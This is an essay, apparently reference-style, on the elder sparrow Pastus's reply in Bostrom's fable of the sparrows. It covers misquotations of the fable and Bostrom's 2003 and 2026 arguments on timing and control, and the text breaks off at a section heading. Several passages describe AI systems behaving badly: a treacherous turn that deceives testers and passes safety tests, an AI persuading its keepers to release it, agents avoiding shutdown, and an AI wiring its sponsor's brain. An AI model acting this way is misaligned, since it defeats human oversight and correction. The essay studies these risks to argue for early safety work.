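# "So let us start there": Pastus's reply in Bostrom's unfinished fable of the sparrows

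## What does Pastus say, and what happens next?

Pastus, the elder of a flock of sparrows, says "So let us start there" in "The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows". The one-page story opens Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what could happen if people built machines more intelligent than themselves. The sparrows want an owl to serve them. When one of them asks whether they should learn to tame owls first, Pastus answers that they should find an egg and think about taming afterwards. The story is an allegory of building powerful artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone knows how to control it.

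Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. According to his website, he now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded. Khatchadourian reports in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a profile in *The New Yorker*, that *Superintelligence* began as the AI chapter of a planned survey of threats to human survival, which also had chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter outgrew the others, and Bostrom pasted it into a new file. The resulting book became a *New York Times* best-seller. Bostrom had previously written a fable about a kingdom and a ravenous dragon to argue that medicine should try to defeat death. The sparrow fable appears between the copyright page and the preface of *Superintelligence*, and the table of contents does not list it.

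Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify because it can only play chess. He calls the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers intend the "control problem". He sets aside the familiar risk that hired programmers may not serve the project's sponsor, since background checks and audits partly address it. He thinks people need new techniques to control the machine itself. He sorts the candidates into methods that limit what the system can do, such as sealing it off from the outside world, and methods that shape its goals.

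The usual word today for giving an AI system the goals and conduct its makers intend is "alignment", which has no entry in Bostrom's index. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. "Capabilities" are the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. An owl's abilities to lift heavy twigs and drive off a cat are capabilities, and whether it will do these things for sparrows is a question of alignment. Bengio and colleagues reserve "control" for the ability to influence a system's behaviour, including by adjusting or halting it, so Bostrom's control problem covers both alignment and control as they define them.

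### The story

It is evening in the nest-building season, and the sparrows are resting after days of hard work. One of them says they are all so small and weak, and imagines how easy life would be with an owl to help build the nests. Another adds that the owl could look after the elderly and the young. A third suggests it could also give advice and watch out for the neighbourhood cat.

Pastus, the elder, proposes that the flock send scouts in all directions to look for an abandoned owlet, or perhaps an egg. He adds, "A crow chick might also do, or a baby weasel." He says this could be the best thing to happen to the sparrows since the opening of "the Pavilion of Unlimited Grain" in a nearby backyard (presumably a bird feeder). The whole flock breaks into loud, delighted chirping.

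Only Scronkfinkle, "a one-eyed sparrow with a fretful temperament", has doubts. "This will surely be our undoing," he says. He asks whether the flock should first "give some thought to the art of owl-domestication and owl-taming", before bringing an owl home.

"Taming an owl sounds like an exceedingly difficult thing to do," replies Pastus, the elder. "It will be difficult enough to find an owl egg ..." He leaves taming for later: "After we have succeeded in raising an owl ..."

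Scronkfinkle squeaks, "There is a flaw in that plan!" But the flock has already taken off to carry out Pastus's directives. Two or three sparrows stay behind and try to work out how to tame or domesticate an owl. They find this very hard but carry on as best they can, afraid that the others will come back with an egg before they have solved it.

### The reply as an argument

Without the dialogue, Pastus's reasoning comes to this:

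1. Taming an owl is exceedingly difficult.
2. Finding an owl egg is difficult too.
3. So the flock should begin with the egg.
4. The flock can think about taming once it has raised an owl.

Pastus's premises are about how hard the two jobs are, but his conclusion is about which to do first, and he doesn't explain how one follows from the other. A sparrow who agreed that both jobs were hard, and taming the harder, might reasonably want to start on taming at once because it will take longer. Pastus's conclusion requires another rule of thumb, perhaps that a small flock should do the easier job first, or that it shouldn't waste effort on taming an owl it may never find. Both rules are common and reasonable, but they apply only when the postponed job can safely wait, and Bostrom denies that it can in the case of superintelligence.

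Pastus postpones the problem of taming the owl but does not deny it. The reply begins by agreeing with Scronkfinkle that taming is a real task, and rates it harder than finding an owl egg ("exceedingly difficult" against "difficult enough"). Pastus never claims that owls are harmless or that taming will take care of itself.

Real-life optimists about AI have often taken other positions. Khatchadourian quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who accepted that people would need to keep the computer's goals attuned to their own but added, "I am not convinced that this will be difficult." The profile also quotes another leading researcher, who compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Pastus neither doubts that taming an owl is difficult nor dismisses the problem as too remote. He is harder to answer because his critics already agree with him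 about taming and have to dispute the order of work instead.

Scronkfinkle wants the flock to think about taming the owl before it arrives. Pastus would take up the question only after the flock has succeeded in *raising* an owl, so on a literal reading nobody has to think about it until the bird is fully grown. Neither of them mentions the period in between, when the owl would be a chick in a nest full of sparrows. Even once the owl is raised, Pastus offers little, saying only that the flock "can think about" the challenge.

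Although Scronkfinkle warns of the flock's undoing, he asks the sparrows only to give the matter some thought first. He does not ask them to give up on owls, or to wait until somebody has a proven method.

### What the narrator concedes, and what nobody says

The sparrows who stay behind side with Scronkfinkle, but the first thing they learn supports his opponent. "They soon realized that Pastus had been right," Bostrom writes. One can only realise what is true, so the narrator is agreeing with Pastus and not just reporting what the sparrows came to believe. The narrator agrees with him about how difficult it is to tame an owl, but does not endorse the order in which he wants to do the work.

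The concession also goes beyond Pastus's argument by adding that taming is exceedingly hard "especially in the absence of an actual owl to practice on". This is a better reason for fetching the egg first than the one Pastus gave, and Bostrom included it even though his sympathies lie elsewhere.

In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), a discussion of the book on the forum LessWrong, the user John_Maxwell thought that the sparrows would learn little without a young owl to experiment on, and compared their position to studying zoology without any animals. He suggested experimenting on many owls and committing in advance to killing each one before it grew too large. Another user, lukeprog, asked whether all the sparrows would be so cautious, and pointed out that people did research on quantum computing without quantum computers and that Alan Turing had learned a lot about computers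 before any existed. These examples show that work in advance is possible, but not that it would be enough for owls, and in the fable the sparrows who stay behind press on without any reported success.

Scronkfinkle never says what the flaw is. In his first speech he makes a prediction and asks a question but gives no reason, and by the time he says the plan has a flaw, the flock has already taken off. Readers who think they remember his objection are supplying it themselves or taking it from the chapters that follow.

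Readers may also be supplying the owl's appetite. No owl appears in the story, and the scouts never find even an egg. No sparrow mentions that owls eat sparrows, and the only threat anyone names is the cat. Bostrom can rely on his readers to know what owls eat. The elder's substitutes, crows and weasels, also prey on small birds or their young, which is probably deliberate. But readers have to imagine the disaster themselves, because the story ends while the flock is still searching.

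In the closing sentence, Bostrom writes that "it is not known how the story ends" and "dedicates this book to Scronkfinkle and his followers". Many people will have read the fable without this sentence, because the extract that Oxford University Press, the book's publisher, put on its blog in August 2014 as *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* stops just before it, with the stayers still at work. The cut changes the tone. In the blog version Bostrom only grants Pastus a point, while in the book he also declines to say who turned out to be right and takes a side anyway.

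Bostrom never states that Scronkfinkle is among the two or three who remain, though one assumes he is. The word "followers" in the dedication also nearly confirms it, since it is natural to see the others as his followers.

### What stands for what

Bostrom does not explain what each part of the fable stands for, but he makes one link in his own words. At the end, the sparrows who stay behind are trying to solve "the control problem", a term he defines a page or so later, in the preface. The other links depend on context or the reader's judgement.

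| In the fable | In the case of AI | Ground for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Taming an owl | The control problem | Bostrom's phrase in the story |
| The grown owl | Superintelligence | The book's title and the publisher's introduction |
| The egg or owlet | An AI system early in its development | Interpretation |
| The crow chick and the baby weasel | Other routes to superintelligence | Interpretation, from Bostrom's second chapter |
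| Pastus and the flock that leaves | People who put capabilities first | Interpretation |
| The two or three who stay | People who work on control in advance | Interpretation, with some support from the dedication |

There is strong support for reading the owl as a machine more intelligent than humans, because Oxford University Press asks above its extract what would happen if people built machines that surpassed human general intelligence. Reading the egg as an early form of that machine is more of a guess, but a fairly safe one. Bostrom discusses Turing's 1950 proposal to build a "child machine" and educate it into an adult mind, which resembles hatching an owl and raising it.

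Readings of the crow chick and the weasel are the most speculative. In the second chapter, Bostrom describes several possible routes to superintelligence besides AI: copying a human brain in software, enhancing human biology, connecting brains to computers, and improving the networks and organisations through which people think together. He remarks that having several paths makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. Pastus's scouts follow the same logic when they fly off in all directions to look for any large animal that will do. However, Bostrom never draws the comparison, and the weasel may just be a joke.

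Nothing in the story links Pastus to a particular person or company. The sparrows who stay behind are easier to match to real people. When Khatchadourian visited Bostrom's institute the year after the book came out, he sensed a belief there that a few technical people, working in obscurity and against the consensus, might save the world. A dedication to Scronkfinkle's followers would suit people who believed that.

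The allegory fits AI worst in its account of where the owl comes from. The sparrows can only find an egg, which will hatch into an owl whatever they do, whereas people design their AI systems. Bostrom counts this as humanity's one advantage: "we get to build the stuff." The LessWrong user gallabytes drew the hopeful conclusion that an AI, if all goes correctly, will be "born tamed". That would end the dispute between Pastus and Scronkfinkle, because making the owl and taming it would be the same task.

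The same user, gallabytes, also tested how much of the fable's meaning readers understood. After praising it in KatjaGrace's reading group as a very clean introduction to AI risk, gallabytes gave it to a number of acquaintances, along with the book's title. Most didn't come close to the intended message. They were more likely to read it as a story about the "futility of subjugating nature to humanity's whims". One forum user's acquaintances are a weak sample, and gallabytes gave no numbers. Still, their reading is fair, because apart from the words "control problem", the page mentions only birds, a cat, a weasel and some grain.

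## How has the reply been retold, misquoted and used?

Retellings of the fable usually leave out Pastus, the elder sparrow. They keep the owl, and often Scronkfinkle, but drop Pastus's reasoning or attribute it to the whole flock. On English Wikipedia, the sparrows speak a line that a journalist wrote two years after the book came out.

### The New Yorker and Observer versions

Khatchadourian retells the fable in three sentences in his 2015 *New Yorker* profile. In his version, the sparrows want an owl to protect and advise them, so they look for an egg "to steal and bring back to their tree". They expect the search to be so difficult that they put off studying how to domesticate owls until they have found an egg. He names none of the sparrows and leaves out both the objection and the sparrows who stay behind.

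Khatchadourian added the theft. Pastus asks the scouts for "an abandoned owlet somewhere, or maybe an egg", and doesn't mention taking one from its parents. To steal an egg, the sparrows would have to deal with a grown owl long before they had raised one.

A less obvious change affects the argument more. Khatchadourian's "until they succeed" most naturally means until the sparrows have found their egg, so his flock would start learning about owls before the egg hatched. Pastus wants to wait until the flock has raised an owl. The *New Yorker* sparrows are therefore much more careful than Bostrom's, and would still have a chick to practise on.

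Khatchadourian also adds a reason that Pastus doesn't state. In the profile, the sparrows postpone their studies *because* the search will be so hard. This is a sensible guess at what Pastus means, but the profile omits his admission that taming an owl is also exceedingly difficult.

According to Khatchadourian, the parable introduces the question of whether an AI would use its abilities in ways that people could not control. That question is about the owl, whereas Pastus and Scronkfinkle are arguing about whether to find an owl first or learn to tame one first. Khatchadourian raises the matter of order a little later, when he reports Bostrom's worry that the control problem will take longer to solve than AI itself, but by then he is no longer discussing the parable.

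Tim Adams retold the story in June 2016, in an interview with Bostrom for *The Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper. He includes Scronkfinkle but leaves out Pastus, and he sums up the flock's thinking in his own words: "why not get the owl first and work out the fine details later?" This is fair enough as a journalist's mocking paraphrase, since the flock does go for the owl first and leave the rest for later.

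### The misquotation

On 6 December 2026, the English Wikipedia article on *Superintelligence* quoted Adams's question as the sparrows' own words. In that version, Scronkfinkle suggests thinking about how to tame the owl, and the other sparrows "demur" because finding an egg will be hard enough. Then they ask, "Why not get the owl first and work out the fine details later?" The editors cite Adams's interview, but the question does not appear in Bostrom's fable.

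The mistake is easy to understand, because the footnotes to Wikipedia's summary of the fable cite newspaper and magazine articles, not the book. An editor who relied on those articles could mistake Adams's summary for dialogue. Readers have little reason to suspect the false quotation, because the quoted phrases around it, such as "into our midst" and "a fretful temperament", are Bostrom's. The clause just before it is also a fair paraphrase of Pastus, who does say that it will be difficult enough to find an egg.

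The false quotation changes the argument, mainly because it treats taming as a detail, while Pastus calls it "exceedingly difficult". Scronkfinkle could answer Wikipedia's sparrows by explaining how hard taming is, but Pastus has already said so. The misquotation also spoils a later moment, when the sparrows who stay behind find taming exceedingly difficult and Bostrom writes that Pastus had been right. In Wikipedia's version, the same discovery would have proved the flock wrong.

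An exchange Khatchadourian heard at the Royal Society in London helps show what gets lost in retelling. A man in the audience told Bostrom that people could not control even basic computer worms. He thought they would be able to work with advanced AI, or for it, but not necessarily contain it. Bostrom answered that people tend to think the problem is either probably hopeless or easy enough to be solved automatically. Both views imply that nobody has to make any effort now.

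The sparrows in Wikipedia's version sound like the second camp. Pastus fits neither camp, because he thinks taming is very hard, intends to attempt it, and still sees no need to begin yet. His reasoning also leads to no effort now, but it is probably more tempting to people who take the danger seriously.

The misquotation also changes who is responsible. In the fable, one elder, Pastus, answers the objection, and the flock flies off to carry out his "directives". Wikipedia attributes the answer to "the other sparrows", which turns a leader's decision into a shared opinion. Readers who compare the sparrows with people building AI will look for different culprits depending on which version they know. Pastus resembles the head of a project, while the flock is more like an industry or a public carried away by enthusiasm.

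Adams's wording, though, makes the sparrows' timing look better than it does in the original, because "get the owl first" could mean getting a chick and starting to tame it the next morning.

"Later" is also an ordinary thing to say about a hard problem, even among Bostrom's colleagues. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom once asked the philosopher Toby Ord how one person's action could affect the total of happiness and suffering in a universe with infinitely many beings. They discussed it at length and got nowhere. "My main thinking is that we can sort it out later," Ord told him. Few people would call that reckless, since leaving a puzzle about infinity unsolved is not dangerous in the way that raising an owl before learning to tame it would be.

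### Readers who had the original

Readers can miss the fable's point even when it is quoted accurately. In September 2014, in KatjaGrace's reading group on LessWrong, the user gallabytes predicted that the book's title and the fable would give even someone who had never read a word on the subject a good idea of where the book was going. But when gallabytes ran a small test, most of the acquaintances who read the fable missed its message about AI. gallabytes added this result to the same comment, calling it "worrying for our ability to make the case to laypeople".

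People seldom volunteer results that contradict what they have just written, so the report is probably honest, but it is very weak evidence. gallabytes gives no numbers and does not say what people had to answer, or how close an answer had to come to count as understanding. There was no comparison group with a different version of the story. The test is also twelve years old, and people who now use AI every day might guess the subject more quickly from a book called *Superintelligence*.

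The acquaintances' usual interpretation, that it is futile to subjugate nature to human whims, would make the dispute between Pastus and Scronkfinkle pointless. If nobody can tame an owl, it doesn't matter whether the flock tries before or after finding the egg, and the sensible course is to leave owls alone, which no sparrow suggests. Another user in the thread, Ben Pace, conceded that the analogy was imperfect but found it useful "for getting the main point across", although it had not done that for most of gallabytes's readers.

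Khatchadourian and Adams did not run this risk, because both told their readers that the story was about AI.

### The sparrows as a warning

Bloggers began using the sparrows as an image for AI in the year the book came out. Beneath the extract from Bostrom on Oxford University Press's blog, a link notice quotes part of a sentence from another site. Its unnamed author compares building AI to breeding a man-eating shark inside our computers, or to sparrows trying to breed an owl. The shark makes it explicit that the animal may eat its keepers, which the fable leaves the reader to infer. "Breed" also fits AI better in one respect than Bostrom's version, where the sparrows look for an egg, because people make their AI systems. But the comparison covers only how dangerous the creature is and leaves out the order of work.

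Adams restored the order with the words "first" and "later". His question is a neat summary of capabilities-first development, which means building more powerful AI first and leaving the problem of controlling it for later. He applied the fable to AI just by telling it in an interview about Bostrom's warnings.

Tom Ough (2025) retells the fable in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter about Bostrom and his Oxford institute from *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, to explain the "beady-eyed owl" on the cover of *Superintelligence*. His sparrows set out to find an egg in defiance of Scronkfinkle, who tells them that the plan will ruin them unless they try to master owl-taming. In the original, Scronkfinkle says the plan will surely be the flock's undoing, and then asks whether they should think about taming first. Ough joins the two remarks, so that the failure to attempt taming becomes the reason the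 plan would ruin the flock. This is very likely the reason Bostrom had in mind. Ough leaves out Pastus and his reply, but Bostrom still reproduces the chapter on his own website, with Ough's permission.

The blogger Terence Eden makes the clearest use of the fable as an argument about present-day AI. In *Book Review* (April 2026), he wrote that the fable "should be the end of the discussion" and added, "Oh Scronkfinkle, why didn't they listen to you?" He wants people to set up safeguards before the technology exists, just as, he argues, the time for nuclear non-proliferation agreements was before anyone had invented the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear explosion, so in his example people followed Pastus's order, developing the technology first and agreeing on safeguards later.

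Eden takes a better example from Bostrom's book. In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in the stock market, and another automatic mechanism helped to end it by suspending trading when prices moved too far. This mechanism worked because its designers had expected events too fast for people to handle and had installed it in advance. Eden asks where the equivalent safety functions are now and whether any AI provider is building them. He acknowledges that some chatbots refuse to give details about weapons of mass destruction, but he sees little else.

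Eden wants working safeguards, whereas Scronkfinkle wanted only some thought beforehand. Eden also doesn't think the owl has arrived, since he dismisses today's language models as less than true AI.

| Version | Sparrow named | What the writer does with Pastus's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Khatchadourian, 2015 | None | Paraphrases it as the flock's belief |
| Adams, 2016 | Scronkfinkle | Paraphrases it as a question |
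| Ough, 2025 | Scronkfinkle | Leaves it out |
| Eden, 2026 | Scronkfinkle | Does not mention it in his own comments |
| Wikipedia, December 2026 | Scronkfinkle | Paraphrases part of it and adds Adams's question as a quotation |

Ough and Eden both write that the sparrows did not listen to Scronkfinkle. This is true of his last protest, which comes when the flock has already taken off. But Pastus did listen the first time. He agreed that taming an owl was hard and answered with a plan that seemed reasonable to him, and two or three sparrows then stayed behind to work on the taming problem. Saying that nobody listened makes the fable a story about stubbornness and implies that the remedy is to pay attention to warnings, which Pastus had already done.

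People rarely mention Pastus by name. No example from an AI researcher, an official or a major news outlet in 2025 or 2026 has turned up, though one could easily exist in a recorded talk or a forum thread. The false quotation does not seem to have spread far, since neither Ough nor Eden repeats it.

Bostrom's other images are better known. The most famous, according to Ough, is the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that is told to improve a paperclip factory and ends up turning the Earth into paperclips. The headline of Adams's interview came from Bostrom's comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb. Researchers have had their own cautionary tales. Khatchadourian reports that Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, told colleagues about Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. The physicist Leo Szilard read the remark the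 next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Pastus's line is also hard to quote. "So let us start there" makes little sense until the writer has explained the egg, the owl and the taming, and most writers have no room left for the line after that. Adams's question needs no such introduction, which may be why Wikipedia's editors quoted him instead of Pastus.

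## What is the flaw in Pastus's plan?

Scronkfinkle never explains his objection, but readers can reconstruct it from Bostrom's other work. Pastus assumes that taming can wait until the flock has raised an owl. Waiting is dangerous if taming an owl takes longer than raising one, an egg could turn up at any time, and the sparrows can't get rid of a grown owl that attacks them.

### Why taming cannot wait

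Taming an owl will probably take longer than finding an egg, and when two jobs have to be finished together, it makes sense to start the longer one first. A cook who is serving stew and salad puts the stew on before washing the lettuce.

The flock also doesn't know how much time it has. Pastus sends scouts in all directions, and any of them might come back with an egg tomorrow. Even if the search took decades, the owlet might then grow up in a week. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) suggested that AI might develop this way, with people needing a long time to build an AI of roughly human ability but the step from there to superintelligence taking perhaps days.

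If the sparrows could send a bad owl away, they could make a mistake and try again. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might be able to block any interference with its main goal. Even if its makers kept it on an isolated computer and communicated with it only by text, it might persuade them to let it out.

Alexander Turner reached a similar conclusion mathematically in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He studied simplified models in which an agent chooses actions to maximise a numerical reward. He proved that under fairly broad conditions, the best strategy for most possible rewards avoids shutdown, because an agent that keeps running has more options. Turner extended the result from ideal decision-makers to many other ways of making decisions, but it doesn't establish how any particular AI system will behave.

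Turner also replies to a view very close to Pastus's, that people should worry about alignment once they know how to build intelligent machines. He sympathises with it because people usually build a technology first and refine it later. Cars came before seat belts, and although people died because of the delay, "it was not the end of the world." Trial and error doesn't work when an error means extinction, because nobody is left to correct it. He concludes that people must solve alignment before they train AI capable of transforming the world.

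Turner gives two more reasons for urgency. First, alignment may require many years of research in which each step depends on the one before, so it would be hard to make up for a late start by hiring more people. Second, developers can deploy impressive AI without having solved alignment. Turner imagines a researcher whose laboratory has just made a breakthrough. The safety experts' worries seem hypothetical, while the personal gain from publishing or deploying is certain, and another laboratory may go ahead even if this one holds back. Pastus promises to think about taming later, but once an owl is building their nests, the sparrows might never do so.

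Turner asks for more than Scronkfinkle did, because he wants a solution beforehand and not just some thought. He makes a good case that having one in advance would be better, but this doesn't show that anyone can find one. Engineers could study crashed cars when they designed seat belts. If sparrows can only learn to tame owls by handling them, they must either take a risk or do without an owl.

### A worked example

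Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose taming an owl takes 15 units of work, and the sparrows complete 1 unit a year without an owl and 3 with one. The search takes 10 years, the egg hatches as soon as they find it, and the owl becomes dangerous a year later.

| Plan | Work done when the egg arrives | Owl becomes dangerous | Sparrows finish taming | Time with a dangerous, untamed owl |
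|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg first, taming afterwards | 0 units | After 11 years | After 15 years | 4 years |
| Both from the start | 10 units | After 11 years | After 11 years and 8 months | 8 months |
| Both from the start, with the egg delayed by 2 years | 12 units | After 13 years | After 13 years | None |

The first row favors Pastus's plan by assuming the sparrows start taming the owl on the day it hatches, whereas he would wait until they had raised it. If they waited until it was dangerous, they would spend 5 years with it untamed.

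Working without an owl is worth doing, even though a year of it achieves only as much as 4 months with an owl and Pastus could fairly call that wasteful. The sparrows have 10 years without an owl and only one year with a harmless one, and each year of work without an owl shortens the dangerous period by 4 months.

If the sparrows found an egg early, they would have less time to work on taming. If a scout brought one back after 3 years, sparrows who had worked on taming from the start would still face 3 dangerous years. Under Pastus's plan they would face 4, as before.

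Now suppose the sparrows can make no progress without an owl. They would face 4 dangerous years whether they started early or not, and delaying the egg would only postpone those years. If they could instead complete 1.2 units a year without an owl, they would have 12 units done after 10 years and finish just in time, with no delay. Pastus and Scronkfinkle could agree on every other number and still disagree about the plan, because what matters most is how much the sparrows can learn before they have an owl. The narrator remarks that taming is especially hard without an owl to practise on, which suggests slow progress rather than none.

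### What a docile owlet can teach

The example assumes that sparrows learn three times as fast with an owlet as without one. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt this in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*. In what he calls the "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to resist correction.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), explains that Bostrom introduced the idea to answer an obvious criticism of his argument that superintelligence would probably end in disaster. The criticism is that developers could test an AI in a safe environment and release it only if it behaved well. In Bostrom's scenario, they do this. The AI cooperates and shows good judgement, and after a few adjustments its test results are as good as they could be. The developers then release it, and the results are disastrous. Bostrom writes that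 "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." Up to a certain point, a more intelligent AI really is safer, so the developers' experience misleads them about what happens beyond it.

The AI might be deceiving its makers, behaving well so that they let it grow. It might even accept shutdown, and malfunction in a reassuring way that leads the engineers to trust their next system too much. But Bostrom also describes a turn that begins without deception. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to achieve the same goal more effectively, by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

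This second case fits owls better. An owlet that takes food from sparrows behaves well because it can't catch one yet, not because it is plotting against them. The sparrows can therefore infer little from its good behaviour about what it will do once it can catch them.

In the extreme case, the sparrows learn no more from an owlet than from an empty nest, and they complete 1 unit of taming work a year throughout. Under Pastus's plan, they would finish taming after 25 years, having spent 14 of them with a dangerous owl. Starting both jobs at once would cut those 14 years to 4. An early start therefore shortens the dangerous period by 10 years, compared with 3 years and 4 months in the original example.

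The treacherous turn therefore undermines the best argument for getting the egg first. It is also a problem for Scronkfinkle's followers, because if good behaviour in an owlet proves little, the sparrows can't use it to check whether a taming method works, including one they devised in advance. They might finish all 15 units of work and still not know whether they had tamed the owl.

### What Bostrom concluded in 2003 and 2014

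Bostrom dedicated his book to Scronkfinkle, but he has never simply favoured going slowly. In a short section of his 2003 paper, he considered whether to speed up or delay superintelligence. He thought that if it was possible, people would probably build it sooner or later, so they would have to take the risk at some point. Once it existed, it could help with other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both technologies without that help. Bostrom concluded that people would minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

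Bostrom's website now describes the paper as arguing that people should solve the alignment problem before they create superintelligence. That is true of most of the paper. Bostrom argued that an AI with a clear top goal would have no reason to change it, since doing so would make the original goal harder to achieve. Its makers therefore had to choose the right goal at the start. But the description leaves out the paper's conclusion about speed, which favors Pastus's view. The paper is weak support for either view, since Bostrom lists it as "Some cursory notes; not very in-depth."

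In Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He calls this "differential technological development", and it concerns the order in which technologies arrive more than the overall speed of progress. In the worked example, the flock could close the gap by holding back the scouts for two years, or by raising the output of the sparrows who stay behind from 1 unit a year to 1.2. If both groups worked faster, the flock might gain nothing.

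*Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the LessWrong reading group, includes two of Bostrom's more specific conclusions. He argued that people probably shouldn't celebrate advances in computer hardware. In the fable, such advances would be like giving the scouts stronger wings. He also noted that people who care only about those already alive have a reason to want faster progress, because advanced technology might save some of them from dying, a point he returned to twelve years later.

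### The 2026 paper on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He asks when people should launch superintelligence if they count only the interests of those now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves aside exotic considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

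His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If it goes well, it stops ageing and keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, launching increases life expectancy when

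(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so people gain on average as long as x is below about 97%. This depends heavily on the promise of very long life. If success raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a cost, because people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

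t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the probability of disaster at the start and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 8 months. With a 50% risk it is 9.4 years. Very slow safety progress often favours an early launch, since people would die waiting for little improvement, and very fast progress does too, because the risk soon becomes small.

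The next model comes closest to the fable because it quantifies the narrator's point about having an actual owl to practise on. Bostrom divides the wait into the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately leaves undefined, and a pause between building it and releasing it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only theory and weaker systems. Once it exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own research. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall", with rapid progress for a few months and then slower progress.

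In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and research reduces it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. Research then reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, and at 25% a year for the following year. The best pause after AGI arrives is about 9 months. If people can also speed up AGI's arrival, the best plan is to get it immediately and pause for 1.3 years. If the risk starts at 80% instead, hurrying no longer helps, and the best plan is to use the full five years and then pause for another 2.2. These figures assume that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and that people value future years somewhat less than present ones.

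Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the fable's terms, that means fetching the egg quickly and doing much of the taming afterwards, which is closer to Pastus's plan than to Scronkfinkle's. But in Bostrom's model, AGI can't cause the catastrophe until people choose to launch it, so they can study it for as long as they like, as if the owl were in a cage. With that cage, the sparrows in the worked example would never face a dangerous, untamed owl, and Pastus's plan would only make them wait 3 years and 4 months longer for a tame one. Bostrom acknowledges that in reality there may be no single moment of launch, and he warns that AI systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous during the pause before launch.

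His model of testing also makes Pastus's plan look safer than it would be if a system were preparing a treacherous turn. In the model, the probability that a system fails a safety test equals the probability that it would cause a catastrophe, so a system with an 80% risk fails four tests out of five. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. A system preparing a treacherous turn would pass the tests, and the developers would launch it sooner because of its good results.

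### Does the paper change the fable's moral?

Critics have mostly objected to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström had praised *Superintelligence* as possibly the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, but he writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's new paper came as "a bit of a shock". He cares about future generations, as he thinks many people do, and the calculation gives that concern no weight. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, but Häggström suspects that policymakers will use it as if it did.

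A reader on LessWrong tested how much this decision affects the results by rerunning Bostrom's basic timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%, and people alive today could still expect roughly 1,000 years of life. The same reader found an error in one of Bostrom's tables. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, his formula gives a wait of about 31 years, not 14.

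The objection is strong because a small concern for future people changes the answer from months to years. Bostrom accepts much of it. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or claim to endorse it all things considered. He thought it worth working out because it could be one part of a more plausible view. He had also planned to analyse the timing that would best protect humanity's long-term future, but put this off for later work "which might never get done".

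The paper mostly answers a different question from the one in the fable. Pastus and Scronkfinkle disagree about which job to do first, and no sparrow is dying while they search. Bostrom asks how long people should wait when people die because of the delay. If the elderly sparrows were dying every day and an owl could save them, Scronkfinkle would have to explain why the delay was worth their deaths.

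On one point, however, the 2026 paper does strengthen Pastus's case. The fable's narrator mentions the value of a real owl only in passing, while the paper treats it as a reason to hurry. Bostrom still wants people to prepare early and to make AI safer before they release it. Beside the cover of *Superintelligence* on his website, he complains that people could have used the years since the book came out to prepare, but mostly spent them "on the couch munching potato chips".

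## Has AI been developed in Pastus's order?

Bostrom's remark about the couch is only partly fair. A few researchers worked on alignment before anyone had a capable AI system to study, and the leading AI companies now study it on the systems they build. Pastus would have left taming alone until the owl was grown, so people have not followed his order exactly. They have come close, though, because companies have built very capable systems without knowing how to control much stronger ones, and some of the people in charge of the work say so openly.

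### Taming without an owl

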